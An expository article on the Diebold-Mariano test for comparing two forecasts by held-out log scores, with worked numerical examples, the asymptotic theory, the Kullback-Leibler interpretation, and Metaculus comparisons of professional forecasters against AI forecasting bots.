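# Comparing two forecasting models by held-out log likelihood with the Diebold-Mariano test

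## Scoring two predictive densities on held-out data

The Diebold-Mariano test assesses whether one of two forecasts is more accurate than the other. The economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published it in 1995, and forecasters of inflation, wind, electricity prices and insurance claims now use it. It works with almost any numerical measure of accuracy. When the forecasts are probability distributions, a common measure is the log likelihood, which gives the better score to the forecast that assigned more probability density to the value that occurred. The test takes the difference between the two scores on each observation, averages the differences, and divides the average by its standard error. *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (2024), which applies the test to earthquakes in Italy, describes it as "a carefully adapted Student's t-test". Much of the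 adaptation deals with observations that depend on one another over time, and without that dependence the test is very nearly the ordinary t-test.

Two forecasts will almost never tie exactly, even if they are equally good, so comparing them requires a test of whether the difference could be luck. Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, imagines two forecasts of US inflation, one from a survey of professionals and one from the prices of inflation-indexed bonds, with mean squared errors of 1.80 and 1.92. The survey has the smaller error in this sample, but the two averages alone don't show whether that is due to chance.

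### Densities and log scores

A predictive density is the probability density a forecast assigns to each possible value of an observation. For an outcome with a few possible values, such as rain or no rain, the forecast assigns probabilities instead. The log score, log f(y), is the natural logarithm of the density or probability the forecast f assigned to the value y that occurred, measured in nats. A forecaster who gave rain an 80% chance scores log 0.8 = −0.22 if it rains and log 0.2 = −1.61 if it doesn't.

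Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the log score to a 1952 paper by the statistician I. J. Good and warn that the literature uses both sign conventions. Here, a larger score is better, but most recent papers, such as *Forecaster's Dilemma* by Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), put a minus sign in front and treat the score as a penalty. Reversing the sign of both scores only reverses the sign of the test statistic.

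Forecasts are scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, because scoring by the probability itself can reward exaggeration. The *Scores FAQ* of the forecasting platform Metaculus shows this with the chance of rolling a six on a fair die. If the score is the probability itself, a forecaster who reports the true 17% averages 0.72, and one who reports 5% averages 0.80. Under the log score, the first averages −0.45 and the second −0.54, so the honest report does better. Statisticians call a score a proper scoring rule if reporting one's actual belief gives the best expected result.

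The log score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Raising an event's forecast probability from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 nats if the event happens and loses 2.3 nats if it doesn't.

Unlike a probability, a density can exceed 1, so the log score for a continuous quantity can be positive. The score also depends on the unit of measurement. For example, recording a length in centimetres instead of metres lowers every log score by log 100. A single log score therefore means little by itself, but the difference between two forecasts' log scores on the same observation does not depend on the unit, because changing the unit shifts both scores equally.

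### Why the observations must be new

A held-out sample is a set of n observations used only to score the models, not to fit them. It is needed because people usually fit models by maximum likelihood, which, as Waghmare and Ziegel point out, picks the parameter values that give the highest total log score on the training data. If the model's family of distributions includes the true one, the fitted model will therefore score at least as well on those data as the true distribution does, because it has adapted to chance features of the sample.

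In a simulation in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, Lindgren (2026) drew 20 training points from a known model, fitted three models to them, and then drew 2,000 fresh points. All three fitted models had a smaller mean squared error than the true model on the training points (1.19 to 1.25, against 1.43) but a larger one on the fresh points (6.99 to 8.29, against 6.68). Lindgren also used a score that is equivalent to the log score for normal distributions. On that score, the fitted model with the right structure beat the true model by about 0.03 nats per observation on the training points but trailed it by about 0.21 on the fresh points. Overfitting explains only part of this reversal, because half of the test range lies outside the range of the training points, so the fitted models were also extrapolating.

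Each observation held out for testing is one fewer for estimating the parameters, but a small test set gives a noisy comparison.

### The score difference and its standard error

Let f_A and f_B be the two predictive densities. The score difference on observation t is

d_t = log f_A(y_t) − log f_B(y_t),

so a positive value favours A. Its average over the held-out sample, mean(d), estimates how much better A does per observation in the long run.

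The null hypothesis is the claim that a test can provide evidence against. Here it is that the two models have equal predictive ability, meaning that the expected score difference is zero and any lead in the sample is due to chance. Two quite different densities can have the same expected score if each does well where the other does badly.

To judge whether a lead could be chance one needs the standard error, the amount by which an average typically varies from one sample to another. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, offers a simple case. On 100 true-or-false questions, one model gets 50 right and another gets 52. Draw a different set of 100 questions and a score of about 50 would typically move by 5, so a lead of 2 is nothing unusual. For n independent score differences with sample standard deviation s, the standard error of their mean is s / √n, and the simplest form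 of the test statistic is

mean(d) / (s / √n), where s² = Σ(d_t − mean(d))² / (n − 1).

If the null hypothesis is true and n is large, this ratio approximately follows a standard normal distribution. The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a statistic at least as far from zero as the one observed. Researchers conventionally reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05, which for a two-sided test means a statistic above 1.96 or below -1.96. The p-value is not the probability that the forecasts are equally good, and a large p-value does not show that they are.

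Published work uses this plain version when independence is a reasonable assumption. *From point forecasts to multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2022) uses the ordinary sample standard deviation for day-ahead electricity price forecasts, though with scores other than the log score. *Ensemble distributional forecasting for insurance loss reserving* (2022) uses log scores but replaces s with the root mean square of the differences, without subtracting their mean. This is legitimate because the expected difference is zero under the null hypothesis. The two versions nearly agree unless the mean is large relative to the scatter.

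### Eight observations

Suppose forecast A is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and forecast B is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Their log densities are

log f_A(y) = −0.919 − 0.5y²

log f_B(y) = −0.919 − 0.693 − 0.125y²

and subtracting the second from the first gives d_t = 0.693 − 0.375y_t². The 0.693 is log 2, the cost to B of spreading its probability twice as widely. In return B loses less when the outcome is far from zero. The two forecasts score equally at a distance of 1.36; nearer than that A does better, and farther out B does.

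Eight held-out observations give these scores, in nats:

| y | Log score of A | Log score of B | d_t | Squared deviation of d_t from its mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.044 | −1.643 | 0.599 | 0.144 |
| −1.2 | −1.639 | −1.792 | 0.153 | 0.004 |
| 0.3 | −0.964 | −1.623 | 0.659 | 0.193 |
| 2.1 | −3.124 | −2.163 | −0.961 | 1.394 |
| −0.8 | −1.239 | −1.692 | 0.453 | 0.054 |
| 0.1 | −0.924 | −1.613 | 0.689 | 0.220 |
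| −1.5 | −2.044 | −1.893 | −0.151 | 0.137 |
| 1.0 | −1.419 | −1.737 | 0.318 | 0.010 |

The differences sum to 1.76 nats. Since the sum of log densities is the log of their product, the likelihood ratio is e^1.76, or about 5.8, which means A gave the eight outcomes together about 5.8 times the density that B did. The mean difference is 0.220 nats. *Dynamic conditional density network of wind vectors* (2026) exponentiates such means to express them as percentages. Here e^0.220 is about 1.25, so the geometric mean of A's densities at the outcomes is about 25% higher than B's.

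The standard deviation s is 0.555, so the standard error is 0.555 / √8 = 0.196 and the statistic is 0.220 / 0.196 = 1.12. The two-sided p-value from the normal distribution is about 0.26, nowhere near 0.05. (With the root mean square in place of s the statistic would be 1.10.)

The likelihood ratio from these eight numbers is nearly six to one in favour of A, yet the test statistic computed from them is unremarkable. The likelihood ratio compares A and B as explanations of the data. Someone who was sure that one of them was the true distribution, and thought the two equally likely beforehand, would now give A a probability of 85%. The test does not assume that either density is true. It estimates uncertainty from the scatter of the differences, which is wide in this sample.

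A single observation, 2.1, accounts for 65% of the total squared deviation. Without it, the mean would rise to 0.389, the standard error would fall to 0.116 and the statistic would be 3.36, which would look like overwhelming evidence for A. But dropping it would be a mistake because B scores better than A on large values. A's score can exceed B's by at most 0.693 nats on any observation, but can fall below it by any amount. A value of 2.1 is also plausible under both forecasts. If A were the true distribution, about one in four samples of eight observations would contain a value at least that far from zero; if B were, an average sample would contain two or three. Eight observations are too few to establish how often such values occur, and the choice between A and B depends on that frequency.

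### Why the differences are paired

Treating the two forecasts' log scores as separate samples and combining the standard errors of their averages gives a standard error of 0.270 for the eight observations, instead of 0.196, and a statistic of 0.82.

The trouble is that the samples are not separate. Both forecasts had their worst score on 2.1 and their best on 0.1. Wang compares this to an exam. If one student scores 50% on this year's paper and another scored 60% on last year's, the second may just have had easier questions; if both sat the same paper, the same gap of ten points means more. Taking the difference on each observation removes the difficulty that the two forecasts share. In symbols,

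variance of d = variance of A's score + variance of B's score − 2 × their covariance.

In the example, the variance of the score difference is 0.548 + 0.034 − 0.274 = 0.308, which is 47% less than the sum of the two scores' variances. The scores are perfectly correlated here because each is a linear function of y². Their difference still varies because A's score falls four times as fast as B's when y² grows.

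Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, also argues for comparing language models on a common set of questions, and calls the gain in precision "free". If the two models' scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, pairing them by question halves the variance of the difference. Miller's worked example mistakenly gives a reduction from 1/6 to 1/9; the correct result is 1/12. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, pairing reduces the gap a typical pair of models needs for significance from 11 percentage points to 8.

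The paired standard error is the correct one whenever both forecasts are scored on the same outcomes, even in the unusual case where their scores are negatively correlated and pairing makes the standard error larger.

### How many observations would be enough

Suppose the true mean and standard deviation of d_t were exactly the 0.220 and 0.555 of the example. The statistic grows with √n, so it would reach 1.96 at about

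n = (1.96 × 0.555 / 0.220)² ≈ 25.

That is not a safe number to plan on. With 25 observations the statistic would be 1.96 on average, and about half of all samples would fall short. The usual target is 80% power, meaning that the test would detect a real difference of this size in four samples out of five. Miller's sample-size formula adds 0.84, the point that a standard normal variable stays below 80% of the time, to the 1.96:

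n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.555 / 0.220)² ≈ 50.

The required n depends on the square of the ratio of scatter to mean, so a true difference half as large, 0.110 nats, would need about 200 observations. A difference that small is plausible because the estimate of 0.220 has a standard error of 0.196, and any sample size planned from that estimate is uncertain for the same reason.

We can also solve the formula for the smallest true difference that the test would detect 80% of the time. With eight observations and this much scatter, that difference is about 0.55 nats. Even if A were the true distribution, its expected lead over B would be only 0.693 − 0.375 = 0.318 nats (the Kullback-Leibler divergence of B from the truth), so the test was unlikely to detect a difference between the two forecasts with this sample.

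In early 2026 Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of ten AI forecasting bots on 99 shared questions. Scores were log-score differences multiplied by 100, so on questions with discrete answers one point is a hundredth of a nat. The bots trailed by 1.25 points per question, with a 95% interval from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead and a one-sided p-value of 0.247. As in the eight-observation example, the side with the better average won most of the individual comparisons. The professionals won 64% of the questions, but many of their losses were by larger margins. For the following season, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of only 0.26 points and a two-sided p-value of 0.935.

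Metaculus warned readers not to take the spring result for a tie, and the sample-size formula supports that warning. The reported interval implies a standard deviation of about 18 points per question. With that much variation, a gap of 20 points, like the one the professionals had in the second quarter of 2025, is clear with under a hundred questions. To detect a true gap of 1.25 points with 80% power, Metaculus would need about 1,650 questions.

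## The forecasts taken as given: Diebold and Mariano's test

The Diebold-Mariano test statistic uses only the two sets of forecasts and the outcomes, so the test doesn't require access to a model. A company may sell forecasts from a model it keeps secret, and a survey of experts may have no model behind it. Metaculus could test a team of ten professional forecasters against the bots, even though nobody could write down the team's model. Diebold and Mariano intended the test to work this way. Diebold, who objects to its later use for comparing models, calls the forecast errors "primitives", meaning that the analysis starts from them, regardless of where they came from.

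Diebold and Mariano (1991), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy I*, proposed a test that worked under broader conditions than earlier ones. It allowed asymmetric measures of accuracy, such as one that penalizes an overestimate more than an underestimate, and forecast errors that were biased, non-normal, correlated over time or correlated between the two forecasts. *Econometrica* rejected the paper after a long delay, with a quarter-page report that, as Diebold recalls, expressed bewilderment that anyone would care about the subject. The *Journal of Business and Economic Statistics* published it in 1995 as *Comparing Predictive Accuracy*, with exact tests for small samples alongside the large-sample test. *Econometrica* published an extension of the test in 1996.

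Diebold works with losses, where smaller is better, and each loss depends on a forecast error, the difference between a single predicted number and the outcome. A predictive density has no single error, but the test still applies because its only assumption concerns the difference between two losses, and the negative log score can serve as the loss. Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk (2008) use the test this way in *Partial Likelihood-Based Scoring Rules for Evaluating Density Forecasts in Tails*, with d_t as the difference between two log scores.

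### One assumption about the score differences

In symbols, the null hypothesis of equal predictive ability is

E[d_t] = 0.

Diebold adds a single assumption, which has three parts:

E[d_t] = μ for every t

cov(d_t, d_{t−k}) = γ(k) for every t

0 < γ(0) < ∞

Econometricians call such a series covariance stationary. Because the mean is constant, A's expected lead over B is one number, μ, and the null hypothesis is that μ = 0. The covariance between two score differences may depend on how far apart they are (the lag, k) but not on the date. At lag zero the covariance is the variance, γ(0), so the variance is constant too. It must also be positive. If it were zero, the score difference would never change, and computing the statistic would require dividing by zero.

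This assumption does not quite guarantee that the statistic has a standard normal distribution in the limit, although Diebold writes that it does and that "it really is that trivial". Suppose a coin toss before the first observation decides whether A's expected lead will be 0.1 nats or −0.1 nats for the entire sample, and each score difference then adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaged over both results of the toss, the expected difference is zero. The autocovariance is 0.01 at every nonzero lag, so all three parts of the assumption hold. But each sample reflects only one result of the toss. With 500 observations, the statistic will be around 4.5 or −4.5, and the test will reject a true null hypothesis about 99% of the time. The researcher could not detect the problem from the sample, because the toss shifts every observation equally and the sample autocovariances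 measure deviations from the sample's own mean.

A proof of the normal limit therefore needs something to rule out dependence that never fades.

### From the assumption to the normal distribution

The derivation starts with the variance of the average. For independent observations this is γ(0)/n. For dependent ones, each pair of observations contributes its covariance as well, and since a sample of n contains n − k pairs at lag k,

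n × variance of mean(d) = γ(0) + 2 Σ (1 − k/n) γ(k), summing over k from 1 to n − 1.

If the autocovariances die out fast enough, the right-hand side approaches

ω² = γ(0) + 2 Σ γ(k), summing over all k ≥ 1,

as n grows. This is the long-run variance. Suppose that neighbouring score differences have a correlation of 0.3 and that more distant ones have none. Then ω² is 1.6 times γ(0), and the correct standard error is 26% larger than s/√n. In a large sample, someone who used s/√n anyway would reject a true null hypothesis about 12% of the time instead of 5%.

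The next step is a central limit theorem, which establishes that the average difference is approximately normal even if the individual differences are not. Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen (2026), in *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing*, trace the usual justification of the test to a theorem that Ibragimov published in 1962. The theorem requires a stricter form of stationarity than Diebold's, in which the whole joint distribution of the differences, not just their means and covariances, stays the same over time. It also has two conditions that Diebold's assumption lacks.

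One condition is that d_t must have slightly more than two finite moments, meaning that E|d_t|^(2+ε) is finite for some ε > 0. This is slightly stronger than requiring a finite variance. If the variance is infinite, the statistic has a different limiting distribution and the usual critical values are no longer valid. The condition applies to the score difference, so what it requires of the outcomes depends on the forecasts. In the earlier example of two normal densities with standard deviations 1 and 2, d_t was 0.693 − 0.375y_t², so the outcome y_t needs slightly more than four finite moments. If the two densities differed only in their means, d_t would be linear in y_t, and y_t would need slightly more than two.

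The other condition is that dependence must fade, which probability theorists call strong mixing. Take any quantity between −1 and 1 that one could compute from the series up to today, and any such quantity computed from the series k or more steps ahead. The mixing coefficient α_k is the largest possible covariance between the two. It must shrink towards zero as k grows, and fast enough that

Σ α_k^(ε/(2+ε)) < ∞.

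The coin-toss series fails this condition because its past reveals the result of the toss, and so does its future, however far ahead.

The fewer finite moments d_t has, the faster its mixing coefficients must decline. If d_t has four finite moments (ε = 2), the exponent is 1/2, and mixing coefficients that decline as a power of k must fall faster than 1/k². If it has only two and a half (ε = 0.5), they must fall faster than 1/k⁵. Series whose mixing coefficients decline geometrically satisfy the mixing condition for any ε. Frederiksen and colleagues point out that many standard models produce such series, including stationary autoregressions, in which each value depends on the previous ones, and the common models of changing volatility in financial markets.

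Under these conditions, if ω² is positive, √n × (mean(d) − μ) converges to a normal distribution with mean zero and variance ω². We have to assume that ω² is positive because it can be zero even when γ(0) is positive. For example, suppose d_t = e_t − e_{t−1} for some independent series e_t. Each e_t is then added to one difference and subtracted from the next, so all but the first and last terms cancel in the sum, and ω² is zero.

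The last step puts an estimate in place of the unknown ω. Any consistent estimate will do, meaning one that converges to the true value as the sample grows, because dividing by something ever closer to ω has the same effect in the limit as dividing by ω itself. Under the null hypothesis μ is zero, so

DM = mean(d) / (ω̂ / √n) → N(0, 1).

Diebold and Mariano's original estimator of ω² combined the sample autocovariances at different lags, and econometricians have since proposed many other estimators. If there is no autocorrelation, ω² equals γ(0) and the simple statistic with s in the denominator has the same limit. The theorem describes what happens as n goes to infinity and doesn't give a sample size that is large enough in practice.

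### The test as a regression

The same statistic comes out of a regression with no explanatory variables:

d_t = μ + u_t.

The least-squares estimate of μ is the sample mean, because the mean minimizes the sum of squared deviations. The t-statistic on this constant is the Diebold-Mariano statistic, as long as its standard error allows for autocorrelation. For the eight observations in the earlier example, the regression command in any statistical package would return a constant of 0.220, a standard error of 0.196 and a t-statistic of 1.12.

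Diebold likes this form because a researcher can add variables to it. His suggestion is an indicator for the state of the business cycle. Let x_t be 1 in a recession and 0 otherwise, and estimate

d_t = β₀ + β₁x_t + u_t.

Then β₀ is A's expected lead in an expansion and β₀ + β₁ is its lead in a recession. Suppose A leads by 0.05 nats in expansions, which make up 80% of quarters, and trails by 0.20 nats in recessions. The overall expected difference is 0.8 × 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.20 = 0, so the null hypothesis of equal predictive ability is true, yet anyone who knew that a recession was under way would want B's forecast. The regression tests the stronger hypothesis that β₀ and β₁ are both zero, in which case knowing x_t gives no reason to prefer either forecast.

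One can use such a result to choose between forecasts only if x_t is known at the time. An official chronology of recessions is compiled afterwards, so it can only explain past performance. Splitting the sample this way also makes the estimates less precise. A hundred quarters would include about twenty in recession. If the noise is independent with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average over those twenty would have a standard error of 0.11 nats, and A's true deficit of 0.20 would be less than two standard errors from zero.

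### Is the assumption believable?

Diebold concedes that the score differences are probably never exactly covariance stationary, just as no economic series is. He treats the assumption as an approximation and gives some reasons to expect it to be a good one.

One reason is that forecasters try to remove any pattern from their errors. If last month's error helped to predict this month's, a forecaster could use it to do better, so a good forecaster's one-step-ahead errors should be unpredictable. Real forecasters fall short of this, but they would have to fall extremely short for their errors to be non-stationary, for example to wander without ever returning to a fixed level.

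This argument is stronger for errors than for scores. The direction of daily stock returns is hard to predict, but large movements tend to follow large movements, so the sizes of the errors are predictable even when their signs are not. The log score depends on the sizes. Coroneo and Iacone (2021), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, note that loss differences can also be autocorrelated when a forecast is optimal under a different loss from the one used to evaluate it. A competent forecaster therefore doesn't guarantee well-behaved score differences, although autocorrelation by itself is harmless if ω̂ accounts for it.

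Diebold's more interesting argument is that non-stationary components may cancel. Forecasters use much of the same information and face the same shocks. Suppose their losses are

loss of A = x_t + ε_A,t

loss of B = x_t + ε_B,t

where x_t is a random walk, a series that adds a new random step each period and so drifts without limit, and the two ε terms are stationary. Neither loss is stationary, but x_t drops out of the difference, leaving ε_A,t − ε_B,t, which is.

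With log scores, changing volatility can cancel in exactly this way. Let the outcome be normal with mean zero and a standard deviation σ_t that drifts over the years. Forecast A gets σ_t right and B always doubles it. Writing z_t for y_t/σ_t,

log f_A(y_t) = −0.919 − log σ_t − 0.5z_t²

log f_B(y_t) = −0.919 − log σ_t − 0.693 − 0.125z_t²

and subtracting gives d_t = 0.693 − 0.375z_t². Both forecasts score worse when the world becomes more volatile, but the term log σ_t is common to both scores and disappears. The z_t are stationary, so the difference is stationary as well.

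The cancellation depends on both forecasts responding to volatility in the same way. If B instead always assumes a standard deviation of 1, A's expected lead is (σ_t² − 1)/2 − log σ_t. That is zero when σ_t is 1 and 0.81 nats when σ_t is 2, so the mean of d_t changes with the volatility. This defence is weakest when an adaptive forecast is compared with a rigid one, which is a natural comparison to make.

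Diebold's most important argument, in his view, is that the assumption of stationary score differences can be checked. He recommends plotting the differences over time, examining their autocorrelations and their spectrum (a breakdown of the series into slow and fast cycles), and testing for trends, breaks and random-walk behaviour. An apparent break does not necessarily violate the assumption. If A's advantage comes and goes at random but in a stable pattern, as it might with recessions, the series can still be stationary over a long enough span, unlike in the coin-toss example, where the toss happened only once.

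The plot is always worth making, but in a small sample, seeing no change in it is weak evidence that the lead is stable. If the differences are independent, the gap between the first-half and second-half averages has twice the standard error of the overall average. Suppose A led by 0.3 nats in the first half of the sample and by 0.1 in the second, and the overall lead of 0.2 is three standard errors from zero. The fall of 0.2 between the halves is then only 1.5 of its own standard errors from zero. The test would show a clear lead for A, but the check would not detect that the lead had shrunk by two thirds.

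### A simulation with a true null hypothesis

One can check whether the normal approximation works at realistic sample sizes by simulating data for which the null hypothesis is true and counting the rejections. A test at the 5% level should reject about 5% of the time. The simulation needs two different forecasts that are exactly equally good, which are hard to find. Diks and colleagues drew independent outcomes from a standard normal distribution and compared two normal forecasts with the correct variance but the wrong means, −0.2 and 0.2. By symmetry, both forecasts have the same expected log score, which is 0.02 nats below that of the true distribution.

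They drew 10,000 samples of 500 observations and ran one-sided tests at the 1%, 5% and 10% levels, with a variance estimate that allowed for autocorrelation. Because their paper is about comparing forecasts in part of the range, they scored the forecasts over a central window from −r to r and repeated this for different values of r. A wide enough window gives the ordinary log score. The rejection rates were close to the nominal levels for every window. With 10,000 samples, chance alone would move an observed rate of 5% by only about 0.2 percentage points. They also report, without giving the figures, that the rates were close with samples as small as 100 observations.

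This is a reassuring result in an easy case. If A is the forecast with mean 0.2, the full score difference is

d_t = −0.5(y_t − 0.2)² + 0.5(y_t + 0.2)² = 0.4y_t.

Each score difference here is a multiple of a standard normal variable, and the differences are independent, so the normal approximation hardly relies on the central limit theorem. The simple statistic with s in the denominator follows Student's t-distribution exactly, and at n = 100 a one-sided 5% test using the normal critical value would reject a true null hypothesis 5.2% of the time. The two forecasts with different variances in the eight-observation example would be a harder test of the approximation, because their score difference has a long tail on one side.

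### Forecasters with no model to inspect

Metaculus's tournaments illustrate what one can learn by taking the forecasts as given. Its professional forecasters relied on judgement and could discuss questions with each other. The bots' makers used various language models and search tools, which they could change during the season.

Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, analysed the spring season. The score on each question is 100 times d_t, with the bots as forecast A. If the bots give Yes a probability of 60% on a yes-or-no question and the professionals give it 75%, the bots score −22 when the answer is Yes and +47 when it is No.

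Metaculus computed its intervals from the t-distribution, which amounts to the simple form of the test for independent observations. The spring interval extends 3.62 points on either side of the bots' average, which implies a standard error of 1.82 and a statistic of −0.69.

The tournament's design dealt with some issues that a model-based analysis would handle through assumptions about the model. Metaculus picked the ten bots for their scores on questions that the professionals did not answer. If it had used the shared questions, the team would have included bots that were merely lucky on them, and its expected lead would have been too high even if bots and professionals were equally good. Metaculus also rejected numeric forecasts that put almost no probability within the question's allowed range. This prevented extremely bad scores, which would have been a problem for the normal approximation,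 but it also meant that the bots were not penalized for their very worst numeric forecasts.

The assumption of a constant mean is doubtful because makers could improve their bots partway through. This matters little if the questions are independent. The average then estimates how the bots compared over the season as a whole, and any drift in their ability adds to the measured scatter, which makes the test slightly too cautious.

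Correlation between questions is the more serious worry, because one surprising event can settle several questions about the same war or economy. Metaculus gave some questions less weight for this reason when it ranked the bots against one another, but all 99 shared questions had full weight. Random sampling from each week's questions probably limited the overlap. If the questions had still come in groups of three, with a correlation of 0.3 between the score differences within a group, the variance of the average would be 1.6 times as large and the interval would extend about 4.6 points either way.

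The bots' standing also varied by question type. They trailed by 2.51 points on yes-or-no questions and by 5.02 on multiple-choice ones, but led by 3.47 on numeric ones. Regressing the score difference on question type would test whether this pattern is more than chance. Metaculus advises against reading much into the pattern, as there were only nine multiple-choice questions. It gave no interval for the 21 continuous numeric questions because their scores failed a test of normality. The central limit theorem doesn't require normal scores, but 21 may be too few for their mean to be approximately normal.

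The summer season's gap was smaller, at 0.26 points, but the estimate was less precise. Its p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, much larger than in spring, and a 95% interval would run from the bots being roughly 6.6 points behind to 6.1 ahead. Wilson also tested whether the bots had improved since the spring and found a p-value of 0.784. The two seasons used different questions, so their scores can't be paired, and the two standard errors combine to about 3.7 points. The change of 0.99 points is negligible by comparison. Bots nevertheless took four of the top ten places on the summer's individual leaderboard, up from one in the spring.

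## Log scores as estimates of distance from the truth

The Diebold-Mariano test works with almost any loss. The main argument for choosing the log score is that the average score difference estimates how much closer one forecast is to the true density than the other, even though nobody knows the true density.

### Why the true density scores best

Let p be the true density of the outcome Y and f any forecast. For every positive x, log x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Setting x = f(Y)/p(Y) and averaging over outcomes drawn from p gives

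E[log f(Y) − log p(Y)] ≤ E[f(Y)/p(Y)] − 1 = ∫ p(y) × f(y)/p(y) dy − 1 ≤ 0.

The p cancels in the integral, leaving the total probability that f assigns to values that can occur, which is at most 1. So no forecast has a higher expected log score than the true density, and only the true density can match it. This makes the log score strictly proper, the term Gneiting and Raftery (2005) use in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* for a score whose expected value is best only for the honest forecast.

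Diks and colleagues, who give this proof, point out that it works only if each density integrates to one. A forecaster who could double a density everywhere, giving it an area of 2, would gain 0.693 nats on every observation without knowing anything more about the outcome. A program that leaves out a normalizing constant can produce the same kind of false advantage.

### The unknown density cancels

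The Kullback-Leibler divergence of a forecast f from the truth is

KL(p, f) = E[log p(Y) − log f(Y)].

It is the average number of nats per observation by which f trails someone who knows p. The inequality above shows that it is never negative and is zero only if f = p. Nobody can compute it directly without knowing p, but the difference between two divergences is another matter:

KL(p, f_B) − KL(p, f_A) = E[log p − log f_B] − E[log p − log f_A] = E[log f_A − log f_B] = E[d_t].

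The null hypothesis of equal predictive ability therefore means that A and B are equally far from the truth, and mean(d) estimates how much closer A is than B. Mitchell and Hall (2005) used this identity in *Evaluating, comparing and combining density forecasts using the KLIC* to extend the Diebold-Mariano test to density forecasts, and applied it to inflation forecasts from the Bank of England and a British research institute. Bao, Lee and Saltoğlu (2007) used it in *Comparing Density Forecast Models* to compare models of daily stock returns. Neither paper's method requires either forecast to be correct.

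Because of the cancellation, we also don't need to decide which density counts as the true one. For example, the true chance of rain given only the date differs from the true chance given this morning's satellite images. Switching from one to the other changes both models' divergences by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same. Mitchell and Hall remark that one may even deny that a true model exists.

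The divergence is only loosely a distance because it isn't symmetric. Suppose the truth and the forecast are both normal with the same mean. If the truth has standard deviation 1 and the forecast has standard deviation 2, the divergence is 0.318 nats. If the truth has standard deviation 2 and the forecast has standard deviation 1, it is 0.807 nats. By this measure, a forecast that is too confident is further from the truth than one that is too cautious by the same factor.

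Bao and colleagues' study is a practical example of comparing wrong models. They combined ten distributions with eight models of changing volatility and scored the resulting 80 models on 1,700 days of returns for each of the S&P 500 and the NASDAQ. They first tested whether each model was exactly right. If a model is exactly right, feeding each outcome into the forecast's cumulative distribution gives independent numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. All 80 models failed this test on both indices at the 5% level.

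The log scores still ranked them. The benchmark was a normal distribution with a standard volatility model called GARCH. On the S&P 500, the best model beat it by 0.041 nats per day, or about 69 nats in total. A test that adjusts for picking the best of many models gave a p-value of 0.007. The paper's abstract reports strong evidence against the benchmark on both indices, but the NASDAQ p-values were 0.145 and 0.097 in two versions of the test, which is weak evidence.

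Bao and colleagues also estimated each model's distance from the truth separately, by fitting a flexible model to the transformed outcomes. By the identity, differences between these distances should match the differences in log scores, but the estimates don't always. Of two S&P 500 models that shared a distribution but differed in their volatility equations, one appeared 0.003 nats closer to the truth but had a log score 0.024 nats worse. The flexible model let the mean of the transformed outcomes, but not their variance, depend on the past, so it would have missed some errors in predicted volatility. Comparing log scores directly requires no such model, which is one reason Bao and colleagues recommend it.

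### Two wrong forecasts can tie

Take again the forecasts A and B from the eight-observation example, normal with mean 0 and standard deviations 1 and 2. If the true distribution has mean 0 and variance v, then

E[d_t] = 0.693 − 0.375v,

which is zero when v is 1.848. At that variance the null hypothesis is exactly true, whatever the shape of the true distribution, although the forecasts are very different and both are wrong. Suppose the data are normal. A's 95% interval then contains only 85% of outcomes, while B's contains 99.6%. Each forecast is 0.117 nats from the truth, A because it is too narrow and B because it is too wide.

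When A and B tie, we can still improve on both by averaging their densities. The logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, so (f_A + f_B)/2 has a better expected log score than either forecast, unless the two are identical. In this example the averaged density is only 0.024 nats from the truth, about a fifth as far as A or B. Without a tie, the average can score worse than the better forecast. Mitchell and Hall, who study weighted averages of densities, warn that combining forecasts does not always help.

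### If one of the forecasts is true

The log score has another advantage when one of the two forecasts happens to be the true density. Suppose we want to test the hypothesis that the truth is A against the alternative that it is B. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, which dates from 1933, identifies the most powerful test, meaning the one most likely to detect a true B among all tests with the same rate of false rejections. This is the likelihood ratio test, which rejects A if

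Σ log f_B(y_t) − Σ log f_A(y_t) > log k,

where k is the value that makes the test reject a true A 5% of the time. Lerch and colleagues point out that the one-sided Diebold-Mariano test with log scores rejects if the same sum exceeds 1.645 × √n × ω̂. The two tests have the same form of rejection region and differ only in the threshold, which the Diebold-Mariano test has to estimate. With any other score, the sum on the left would be a different quantity.

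The two tests can have very different thresholds in a small sample. With eight observations and our two normal forecasts, the likelihood ratio test rejects A if B leads by more than 0.27 nats in total, and it does so 87% of the time when B is true. If ω̂ equals the true standard deviation of the score difference under B, which is 2.12, the Diebold-Mariano threshold is 9.9 nats, which is more than B's expected total lead of 6.5 nats.

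The two tests have different null hypotheses. The null of the likelihood ratio test is that A is true, in which case B would trail by 0.318 nats per observation on average. The null of the Diebold-Mariano test is that the two models have equal expected log scores. With 25 observations, the likelihood ratio threshold for B's total log score minus A's falls to −3.2 nats, so the test can reject A in favour of B even when A has the higher total. This is reasonable if A has a special status as the hypothesis under test, but it would be an odd way to choose between two forecasts.

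Lerch and colleagues measured the remaining loss of power in a simulation. The data came from a standard normal distribution under the null hypothesis, and from a Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom, rescaled to have a variance of 1, under the alternative. They varied a cutoff and chose each sample size so that about five observations would fall below it, which gave 10 observations for a cutoff of 0 and 220 for a cutoff of −2. In the larger samples, the test with ordinary log scores was much more powerful than tests with scores that concentrate on the lower tail, though less powerful than the likelihood ratio test. In samples of about 6 to 10, two of the tail-weighted tests appeared to exceed the theoretical maximum power, but only because they rejected a true null hypothesis more than 5% of the time.

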